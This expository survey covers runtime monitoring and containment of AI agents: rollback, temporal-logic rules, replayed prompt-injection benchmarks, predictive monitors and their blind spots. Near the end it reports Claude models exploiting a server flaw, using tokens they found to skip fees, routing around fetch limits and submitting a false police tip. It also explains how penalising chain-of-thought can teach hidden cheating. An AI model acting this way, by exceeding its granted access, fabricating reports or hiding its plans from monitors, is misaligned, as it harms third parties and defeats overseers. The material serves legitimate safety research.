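The researchers ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all of them. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would catch unfamiliar harms. On ordinary tasks from part of τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. When the user approved every request, the risky workflows took an average of 31 seconds with Cordon, including the wait for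 approval, and 26 seconds without it.

Discarding changes also worked better than repairing the files afterwards. In 15 trials with a faulty agent step, Cordon undid the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Resetting the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never continue. When Git's clean-up command was also run, the task could continue in 12 trials. The remaining failures occurred because Git did not restore changed file permissions.

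Other systems commit more often. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that saves the state of the files around each tool call and restores it if the call fails. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, commit after each cycle in which a data-analysis agent explores, runs code and validates the result. With frequent commits, a failure wastes less work. But if the agent reads the customer database in one cycle and sends an email in another, the check on the second cycle needs a record of the first.

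A checker can also simulate a single call. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 paper on rules that depend on hidden facts, describes a system that applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of its data about the world and checks whether the result would break any rule. The system can allow the action, block it, or return a third verdict when its data are incomplete.

### Effects that software cannot hold

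An outbox, like an edit automaton, fails when the agent needs the result of a held action. In an email negotiation, for example, the software has to release the first message partway through the task, so checking that message before release means checking an intermediate step.

Cordon also can't hold an effect it can't observe. If a plug-in changes an outside service without reporting what it will do, Cordon either blocks it or records that an effect has escaped. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system that saves time by running likely tool calls early. Current sandboxes can reverse changes to files and running programs, and the system does not run a call early if it can't isolate the call's effects.

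Reading information seems easier to handle because it usually changes nothing. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which a cheap model reads freely and a stronger model reviews its progress before any action that changes something. The system can delete a mistaken read from the agent's history. But requesting a web page can send information to the page's owner, so developers can't assume every read is harmless.

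### Effects that software cannot undo

Once an action has affected something outside the sandbox, software may be able to *compensate* for it with another action, such as cancelling a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each tool operation with one that reverses it. *Planarian* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and outside services, records each supported call and prepares an action to undo it. The program applies these actions in reverse order to return to an earlier point. If an agent created a folder and then put a document in it, the program would remove the document before the folder.

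Compensation often restores only part of what changed:

| Effect | Can software hold it back? | Can software undo it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a local file | Yes, in a copy | Yes, if it kept the old version |
| Email | Yes, unless the agent needs the reply | No, a correction does not make the reader forget |
| Payment | Yes, unless the agent needs the confirmation | Sometimes, through a refund |
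| New access key | Only until the agent needs to use it | It can cancel the key, but not reverse what someone did with it |
| Robot movement | Only before it starts | It can move the robot back, but not repair what the robot broke |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation before any action in the last group. The paper also notes that compensation is harder when several agents work at once, because another agent may already have relied on the change.

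Checking a robot's action before it starts may not be enough either, because conditions can change during the movement. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that also runs while a simulated robot acts. With this monitor, the share of runs that continued unsafely when conditions drifted fell from 100% to 22%.

Rollback can even cause harm by erasing the agent's memory of an effect that still exists. In an example from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent asks a service for an access key. The service creates the key, but the agent fails before recording it. The software restores the agent to its state before the request, so the agent asks again and receives a second key, while the first remains valid. The same fault during a payment could charge a customer twice.

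Cordon reduces this risk by keeping its own log of outgoing actions and giving each one an identifier, which prevents duplicates during recovery. After a crash, it resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through. Few agent systems have comparable protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27.

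## Which harms can be recognised before the end

A check on each action can block a harmful one only if the harm is recognisable when the agent proposes the action. Often the same action or sentence could be part of a harmless run or a harmful one, depending on later steps. The table lists eight kinds of harm and the earliest point at which a monitor could be certain of each. It assumes that the monitor interprets the text correctly and has the information it needs, such as a list of private records.

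| Harm | Earliest certain verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reply or email discloses private data | When the model proposes the token or tool call that completes the disclosure | Nothing written later takes the data back |
| An agent acts without approval | When the agent proposes the action | The record already shows whether anyone approved it |
| A model gives a dangerous procedure over many steps | At the step that supplies the last essential part | Each part may be harmless on its own |
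| A reply leaves out a required warning | At the end, or just before the length limit | The warning could still come |
| A reply quotes a false claim and may or may not refute it | At the end, or just before the length limit | The refutation could still come |
| An agent never reports back | Never, unless the report has a deadline | The agent could still report |
| An assistant treats two groups of users unequally | Never from one run | A fair assistant could have given the same answer |
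| A user spreads a harmful request over separate conversations | At the step that completes the harm, if one record covers all the conversations | No single conversation contains enough evidence |

If a user asks for one part of a dangerous procedure in each of four chats, software can join the four logs chronologically. The combined log then has a first point at which the harm can be recognised, as a single long chat would. But it is hard to tell that the chats belong together when the user can open a new account for each.

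Evidence of unequal treatment builds up over many decisions, and no single application settles the question, even in a joint record. Suppose an assistant recommends a loan to 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 similar applicants from another. If the true rate were 55% for both groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the counts were 600 and 500 out of 1,000, the chance would be less than one in 100,000.

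For a procedure given over several turns of a chat, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, show how software can identify the completing step. Their monitor reduces each exchange (a user message and the reply) to yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user pursues a harmful objective and whether the reply contains procedural detail. It uses 15 kinds of fact and ten rules about forbidden combinations. One rule, slightly shortened, is

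F(harmful objective ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help))

where F means "at some point" and X means "in the next exchange". The rule matches if the user states a harmful aim, then asks the model to continue, and the model helps. Until that reply exists, the model could still refuse, so no verdict is possible. SpecGuard therefore holds each reply in a buffer and withholds the one that would complete the pattern. Changing the subject for one exchange would get round this particular rule, but the monitor also records whether an earlier turn established a harmful objective, so other rules can cover longer gaps.

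### The assumption that harm persists

A convenient assumption is that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. C-SafeGen, the method that rewrites one claim at a time, relies on a version of this. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) builds the assumption into its definition of a harmful set, so if a reply is in the set, every longer reply that begins with it is too. Under this assumption, every harmful prefix is a bad prefix in the formal sense.

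They use the assumption to calculate how likely a model is to answer a given prompt harmfully. The obvious method is to sample replies and count the harmful ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical tool, converts that count into limits on the true probability. If none of n replies is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. Their budget of 1,000 tokens allowed roughly 70 replies. At one setting, none of the sampled replies was harmful, so the interval ran from zero to 4.9%.

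Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit by searching. All the possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a prefix is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The search ranks prefixes by their probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful replies, then extends the most promising ones first. After each extension, an *oracle* (any procedure that labels text as harmful or harmless) checks the new prefix. If the oracle labels it harmful, the search stops on that branch and adds the prefix's entire probability to a running total.

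The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, even if the search chooses its branches badly, because it counts separate branches and omits the rest. With the same budget and setting, the total reached about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If that were the true probability, a tester would have to sample 1.7 million replies on average to see a harmful one.

This result proves that the model can produce such replies with at least that probability. It holds for one prompt and one choice of sampling settings, and it can't show that a model is safe. The upper limit still comes from ordinary sampling, so the true probability in this experiment could be anywhere from six in ten million to about one in twenty.

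Adding a prefix's entire probability is valid only if the harm persists however the reply continues. Suppose the oracle flags a prefix that has a one-in-a-million probability, but nine times in ten the reply goes on to refute what it has just quoted. The search would add one in a million to the total, but the probability of a reply that is harmful as a whole is one in ten million, so the lower limit would be ten times too high.

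Three of the experiments avoid this problem because their oracle flags any text that contains one of three listed words or phrases. A word stays in the reply once the model has written it, so the assumption holds automatically. The limits are therefore sound for whether a reply contains a listed term, but that is only loosely related to harm. One flagged reply listed the explosive, under another name, as one of its own ingredients. Another warned that hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi is illegal and then named Scapy, a general-purpose networking package. Nazeri and colleagues also allow the oracle to be a trained classifier or a human moderator, but the verdicts of either are not guaranteed to persist.

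### When later text changes the verdict

When a passage is harmful because of what it contains, later text doesn't remove the harm. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon and then adds that it can't help with such requests, the reader still has the instructions. A classifier that gives too much weight to the closing refusal might wrongly clear the finished reply.

An opening refusal is no more reliable as a sign that a reply is safe. When Nazeri and colleagues asked about robbing a bank, some of the harmful replies first stressed that robbery is a serious crime, then described common tactics "solely for educational purposes". A monitor that cleared these replies after their first two sentences would have missed the harmful content.

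When harm depends on what the whole text conveys, later sentences may remove it. For example, a reply might present bleach as a cure before explaining why it is poisonous, or state the wrong dose of a medicine and correct it in the next sentence. A filter that checks only the final output can judge both replies correctly, provided the reader receives each one in full.

Stopping such a reply partway can itself cause harm. If a service displays text as the model writes it, and a monitor halts the bleach reply after the quoted claim, the reader sees the claim without the refutation. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes genuine quotations without their qualifying sentences as typical of influence operations. A badly timed halt accidentally produces the same kind of text.

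A developer could require every displayed prefix to be acceptable as it stands. That is a safety property, and a monitor with an accurate judge could enforce it by checking text before displaying it. But the model could then never quote a false claim before refuting it. It would have to write "Bleach does not cure infections, although some people claim it does." If the service buffers the output and releases one paragraph at a time, the model can quote and refute a claim in either order within a paragraph.

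The size of a step therefore affects whether harm persists. In SpecGuard, one fact is whether the reply effectively refuses the request, which the software determines from the completed reply. This fact could still change while the model is writing. Once the exchange ends, its facts are fixed, and an apology in the next one doesn't change them. Li and colleagues also build their automata so that a completed match is permanent, which makes persistence under their rules exact from one exchange to the next, but not from one token to the next.

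Direct measurements of how often verdicts reverse are scarce, but tests of guard models on unfinished text give some indirect evidence. Two guard models built for complete replies wrongly flagged roughly half of harmless replies when they judged them in parts. They would probably have flagged some of these replies even when complete, so the share of harmless replies whose verdict reversed was probably smaller than half. Many of those reversals may also have come from mistakes about partial text rather than from later sentences repairing a harmful passage.

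Qwen3Guard-Stream's labelling rule allows for some reversals, because it can count a prefix as unsafe even if a few of its sampled continuations end up safe. Researchers could measure reversals by running the same judge on every prefix and on the finished reply, then having people read each reply whose verdict changed.

### Harm that has occurred, is unavoidable or is likely

An alarm can mean that harm has occurred, that it is now unavoidable, or that it is likely. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 40 metres ahead and the driver is looking at a phone, a crash is likely. If the wall is 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, a crash is unavoidable, although it has not happened yet.

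In runtime verification, a monitor may return "false" after a crash, or before one if no continuation of the run can avoid it. It can't return "false" at 40 metres, because the driver might still look up and avoid the crash, and Aceto and colleagues require every verdict to be irrevocable.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning from control engineering to AI agents. Its guardrails predict where an agent's actions will lead and replace risky actions before they cause a failure. In simulated driving and e-commerce, they kept agents away from outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy. The researchers train these guardrails by reinforcement learning, so the line between risky and safe actions is an estimate.

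To prove that harm is unavoidable, a monitor needs information that rules out every harmless continuation. A length limit or a plan can provide this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions in which a model writes its plan as a short program before any tools run. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite set of states and transitions. A model checker, software that examines every possible path, then tests the plan against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns a description of that path to the model, which revises the plan.

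This makes it possible to detect some omissions before the run starts. One of the rules, for an agent that handles security alerts, is that any incident ticket it opens must eventually be resolved or passed to the response team. A monitor with only the agent's past actions could never report a violation of this rule. But if a path through the plan opens a ticket and contains no later call to resolve it or pass it on, following that path is certain to violate the rule, and CaMeLoT would reject the plan.

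Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, including one that left a ticket open and one that never isolated an infected computer. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express.

The method has limitations. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT treats each loop as if it could repeat or stop at any point, so it can reject a safe plan. Six of the 28 CaMeL policies that the researchers tried to reproduce depended on facts available only during the run, such as who has access to a file. A plan with the right call can still fail if the tool doesn't work. Many agents choose each action only after reading the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to check.

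Judging that a run is likely to cause harm requires a model of how such runs usually continue. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contrasts ordinary monitoring of an observed trace with predictive monitoring, which can estimate the probability of a future violation. One of its examples is Pro2Guard, which represents an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

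Suppose that after an agent reads customer records, the chance that its next step is to email them to a stranger is 20%. The chance that it finishes safely is 10%, and the chance that it does more work and returns to the same state is 70%. The probability h of an eventual leak satisfies

h = 0.2 + 0.7h

so h is 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. If a monitor stopped every run at this state, it would end one harmless run for every two harmful ones. These probabilities come from earlier runs, and a planted instruction that changes the agent's behaviour would make them wrong.

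Other predictive monitors sample possible continuations. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* combines this approach with rules in temporal logic and adds monitors that intervene before a predicted violation. Ferrando suggests that a language model could supply the continuations, and that the monitor should use ordinary verdicts when the predictions are unreliable.

Nazeri and colleagues found a clear statistical warning sign. In one experiment, the token "IAA" was unlikely but consistently among the model's ten most probable choices, and the model produced flagged replies after choosing it. The token is harmless in itself, and harmless text could still follow it, so a monitor that stopped the model there would be acting on a prediction, however accurate.

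### What the logics can express

A formal verdict also requires a language for stating the rule. TemporalGuard, as Kekatos and colleagues describe it, treats a conversation as a trace, converts the messages into yes-or-no facts, and checks rules written in *past-time linear temporal logic*. The operators of this logic refer only to the present and earlier steps, so the monitor can evaluate each rule as soon as a step is complete. For example, a rule might require that whenever the assistant recommends a dose, the user has already given their age.

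Some rules about the future can be reworded to fit this logic. In one of the survey's examples, an alarm must sound within k steps of a shift in the system's behaviour. At each step, the monitor can check whether a shift happened k steps ago with no alarm since.

A limit on the false alarm rate over a rolling window is harder, because the logic has no arithmetic. Developers can sometimes encode a limit as a list of forbidden patterns, but the list may be enormous. If the limit is five false alarms in any 100 checks, a sixth alarm breaks it when the other five occurred in the previous 99 checks, and those five can be arranged in about 71.5 million ways. A program that can count needs to store only the last 100 results. Kekatos and colleagues therefore point to logics that can count and add, and to languages designed for streams of numbers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*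 (2026) also treats numerical stream monitors as a complement to temporal rules.

Counting false alarms still requires someone to decide which alarms were false, and the trace must include that decision. A false-alarm rate of 1% over the last 1,000 checks describes only those checks, so drawing conclusions about future ones requires statistics.

Other systems have less expressive rule languages. *RvLLM* (2025) checks language models against rules written by subject experts, but its language can't express more complex knowledge and behavioural constraints, a limitation noted in its conclusion. SpecGuard's only temporal operators are "at some point" and "in the next exchange", and it uses stored facts in place of longer histories.

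Richer operators would not help with some kinds of harm. The survey discusses claims that are logically sound but misleading because readers infer more than the premises support. Checking each sentence against the evidence would not catch these claims.

### Harms without an agreed definition

Critics of the formal approach can object that most harms have no agreed definition, so classifying them by their bad prefixes is pointless. Formal-methods researchers concede part of this. Li and colleagues note that nobody had written down which patterns of conversation count as a jailbreak, whereas designers of self-driving cars can formalise traffic law. Kekatos and colleagues found no generally adopted specification of what an automated fact-checker should guarantee beyond accuracy.

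Li and colleagues respond by defining smaller facts that people can check. They exclude any fact such as "the reply delivers harm", because a rule based on it would only repeat a classifier's conclusion. But their software uses fixed text patterns to decide which facts are true. If those patterns miss a paraphrase, the monitor will apply its rules exactly to an incorrect description of the conversation.

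The classification needs only a judge of finished outputs, which could be a panel of people, and not a formal definition of harm. A prefix is bad if the panel would judge every possible completion of it harmful. An unfinished reply that lacks a required warning is not bad in this sense as long as there is room to add the warning, even if nobody can define an adequate warning in formal logic.

Applied to a trained classifier, this definition weakens the case for calling early alarms verdicts. After almost any prefix, some continuation might change the classifier's label, such as a long refutation or a string of words that happens to cause an error. The classifier may then have no bad prefixes. In that case, an alarm based on how the classifier would probably label the finished reply would always be a forecast, even after the model had written something most people would call harmful. Developers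 can still use such alarms, but they have to justify them with measured error rates rather than the theory of safety properties.

For some requests, the trace never contains enough information to recognise harm. A security tester and a criminal might send the same request for code that exploits a software flaw, give the same explanation and receive the same reply. The two traces are identical, so neither a streaming monitor nor an endpoint filter can tell them apart. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* generalises this point. If attackers can reproduce all the context that a safeguard relies on, the safeguard can't be reliable for such dual-use tasks without also withholding useful help from honest users.

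The paper proposes adding trusted credentials that attackers can't easily copy and that predict how someone will use the model's help. A service could then adopt the rule "never give exploit code to a user without a valid credential". This rule has the same form as a rule about approval, and software can check the credential before the model writes its first token.

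## How much warning real agent runs give

Software that checks each tool call before it runs needs very little warning. It can stop an unapproved deletion even if the proposed call is the first sign of trouble. A person who has to read the run before deciding needs minutes. A monitor that works in the background needs at least a step or two, because the agent keeps acting while the monitor checks. Recorded runs show how early warning signs appear and how often the same signs appear in harmless runs.

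### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules in temporal logic, to agent runs that others had recorded. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. In 6,680 of these, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, worked on a user's task in an environment that contained an attacker's instruction, and in 1,931 of them it did what the attacker wanted. Another 123 runs contained no attack. The paper also uses 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

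They wrote five rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain kind of action. The five kinds are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. In logic, the first rule is

□ ∀a: destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)

where □ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at some point so far". The rule refers only to the present and the past, so a monitor can judge each call as soon as the agent proposes it. Software classified the calls by keywords in the tools' names. A name containing "delete" counts as destructive, for example, and one containing "confirm" counts as an approval.

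At least one rule flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. The table shows when the first alarm came.

| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When an alarm on AgentDojo came early, the median lead was one tool call, the average was about 2.2 and the longest was 13. Alarms came later on STAC partly because its designers meant the early calls in each chain to look harmless, so most of what a rule can catch is in the last call.

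If software checks every call before it runs, and the conditions for prevention hold, an alarm at the harmful call is as good as an earlier one. An earlier alarm makes a big difference to a human supervisor, because an agent can make its next call within seconds.

The 52.4% probably overstates how often the monitor detected an attack early, because the agent also works on the user's task during an attacked run. Suppose the user asks it to pay a bill, and an instruction hidden in the bill then gets it to send money to the attacker. The rule about money flags the legitimate first payment. This counts as an early warning, but the same alarm would have gone off without any attack. The published figures don't separate these cases from alarms caused by the attack.

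The rules also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 22% to 38%. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 41 false alarms for every correct one. The researchers consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

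Results for other models varied. Across 22 sets of AgentDojo runs, the rules caught between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and flagged between 17% and 35% of harmless runs. All these results come from replayed runs, so they can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. It might have given up or found another way to carry out the attacker's instruction.

### Rules about history without the history

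In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works alone. The agent can't propose an action and wait for a reply, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools is for requesting approval, so the condition "approved" is never true. A rule against deleting anything without approval therefore forbids all deletion, and checking actions against a simple list of risky ones would give the same verdicts.

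STAC allows several user messages, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 attacks. To check whether approvals are rare in agent runs generally, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. τ-bench could therefore test the rules properly on harmless runs, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because it has no labelled attacks.

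The attack benchmarks all record the order of calls but not their times, so they can't be used to test requirements such as "export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours". The researchers wrote their own logs to try this rule, and MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express time limits, but not how often agents break them.

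Treating every risky action as a violation causes false alarms, most clearly in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs (19 of 24). A bank's assistant has to move money to do its job, so a monitor that blocked every flagged run would stop about four in five legitimate tasks. In the travel tasks, which involve fewer payments and messages, the rules flagged only 11.1% of harmless runs, but also only 16.5% of the attacks.

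A rule can do better if it uses information that the record does contain. For example, an agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in each of two runs. The first payment goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while the second goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The researchers replaced the rule "no payment without approval" with one that flags only payments to payees that have not already appeared in structured account data.

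On its own, the original payment rule flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44% of harmless runs. The new one flagged 70% of the attacks and 24% of the harmless runs. The harmless figures come from only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the new rule also removed 75 alarms and added none. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. A rule that relies on history also gives attackers a reason to plant false history, so the monitor has to distinguish the trustworthy parts of the record from the rest.

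The monitor still can't catch some attacks because the harm is in the wording, not the type of action. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which many of the dangers are things like bad advice or misinformation, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Better records would not help much there. The monitor would also need to judge meaning, which would introduce errors of its own.

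### Estimating the chance of a violation

A monitor can try to get more warning by forecasting violations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that models a run as a Markov chain, estimates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. *SafetyDrift*, another system for predicting agents' violations, also models runs as Markov chains.

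In one example, a household robot has to make dinner and must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is one state. Software then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In 31 of the 184 cases that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability of that change is about 17%.

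A Markov chain predicts the next state from the current state alone, so the state has to include any earlier events that matter. For an agent that handles customer records, the state would need to show whether the agent has already read any. Adding facts to the state makes the forecast more specific but leaves less data for each state, because ten yes-or-no facts can produce up to 1,024 states. Experts can reduce the number by ruling out impossible combinations.

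For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. If a car must stop within 100 time steps of meeting a yellow light, the countdown starts at 100. Stopping cancels the countdown. If it reaches zero first, the run enters a permanent violation state.

ProbGuard's published warning times come from Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The researchers learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. For each of seven simulated scenarios, the table gives the average number of seconds between the warning and the violation. A higher threshold makes the monitor intervene sooner.

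| What the car should have done | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid a collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid a collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
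| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard gave some warning in all seven scenarios. The longest warning at a threshold with no false alarms was 15.84 seconds, which matches the 0.3 column. But that column also has three warnings of less than a second. One of them, at 0.01 seconds, would come too late to use because ProbGuard takes about a tenth of a second to make its estimate. Any long warnings for those three scenarios appear only at stricter thresholds, and the paper does not claim that those thresholds produced no false alarms.

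These warning times don't apply to an agent that sends email or runs commands. A car approaching a junction too fast is in visible danger for several seconds, because it can't change speed instantly. An office agent has no such physical limit, and can go from harmless reading to a data breach in a single tool call.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated household agents driven by a language model. Warning the agent in its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it had completed without a monitor. The strictest setting, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks because halting also stops runs that would have ended well. The agents often turned back when warned, so a forecast can be useful even if it's sometimes wrong.

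### Points of no return

A chain learned from examples is poor evidence that a run has passed the point after which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose 30 recorded runs entered some state and all ended in a violation. A chain built from raw frequencies would put the chance of recovery at zero, but if the true chance were 9%, about one in seventeen sets of 30 runs would still contain no recoveries. ProbGuard usually avoids such zeros by adding one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. With two possible next states, the estimated chance of moving to the safe one would then be 1/32, or about 3%, which depends more on the choice of method than on the recorded runs.

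The opposite problem arises when an agent runs for a long time. If every step has a 2% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is 64% after 50 steps and 98% after 200. Over an unlimited run it approaches 100%, whatever state the agent is in now. An alarm based on the chance that a violation will *ever* happen would flag every run. A developer has to estimate the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps instead, such as the next five.

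Agents that act through tools should rarely reach a point of no return before the harmful call, because software can refuse a tool call until the moment it runs. The exceptions are effects already under way, such as a scheduled payment that will go out unless someone cancels it. A state with a high risk of violation is therefore a good reason to check the next calls more carefully, but a weaker reason to end the run.

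### Reading the whole record

More visibility does not guarantee that a monitor will notice a violation. In *Claw-Eval*, a model judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations even though it had the full transcript, and adding audit logs did not help. Because the judge had the agent's steps and misread them, this result does not support watching steps over checking only the final output.

The result is better evidence for deterministic checks, which are programs that test a fixed condition and always give the same answer for the same record. If an agent must not send an email, a program can search the log for calls to the email tool, and it won't miss one because the log is long. But it can find only what someone has thought to specify. The sample is also small. With only 27 violations, the judge's true miss rate on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%.

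### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Benchmarks contain attacks that researchers designed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites when no one was attacking the models. The cases fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool.

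On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated test that required it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

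Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam label limited the damage, and no check at Anthropic contributed to that.

This run gave almost no warning. Opening and reading a page are harmless, and the first clear sign of trouble was the text the model entered in the form. A gate that held every form submission to an outside website could have stopped the tip at the last moment. Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A monitor that enforced only those instructions might well have let the tip through. The five rules from the replay study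 might have missed it too, since none of their keywords would match a tool called `click` or `submit_form`.

Other cases had more steps at which a check could have intervened. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. A monitor could have flagged the copying before the model ran any commands there, but it might also have flagged ordinary debugging.

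Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. In a separate case, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. A rule that an agent may use only credentials its operator gave it would cover both cases. Like the rule about payees, it depends on where a value came from, so the monitor would need a record of each token's source. The monitor could then block the first request that used a token the operator hadn't provided.

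Anthropic had records of such runs long before it found the problems in them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth case was from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

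Searches like these can help developers write better rules, but they can't prevent the actions they find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might still have missed the false tip, because visiting websites was part of the model's task.

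According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built more tools, which blocked all the October cases in its tests. The company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. If that restriction had been in place in July, the model could not have sent the tip, even if no monitor had recognised it as false.

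## What happens when a model's reasoning is penalised in training

A developer who finds bad behaviour in an agent's records can block similar actions in future or train the model not to attempt them. Training is riskier when the evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, where models sometimes state a plan to cheat. If training penalises such statements, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. Blocking a run avoids this risk because it leaves the model unchanged.

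In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Suppose a model gains one point if its code passes a set of tests and loses one if a monitor flags its reasoning. The table compares three ways the model could work, using invented rates.

| Behaviour | Passes the tests | Flagged | Average score without penalty | Average score with penalty |
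|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheating, with no mention of the plan | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, open and silent cheating score the same, so training does not favour hiding the plan. With the penalty, open cheating scores worst and silent cheating scores best. A larger penalty would not help, because the monitor flags silent cheating and honest work equally often, so silent cheating stays 0.7 points ahead. Honest work could score higher only if the monitor flagged silent cheating more often than honest work.

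### Cheating on coding tests

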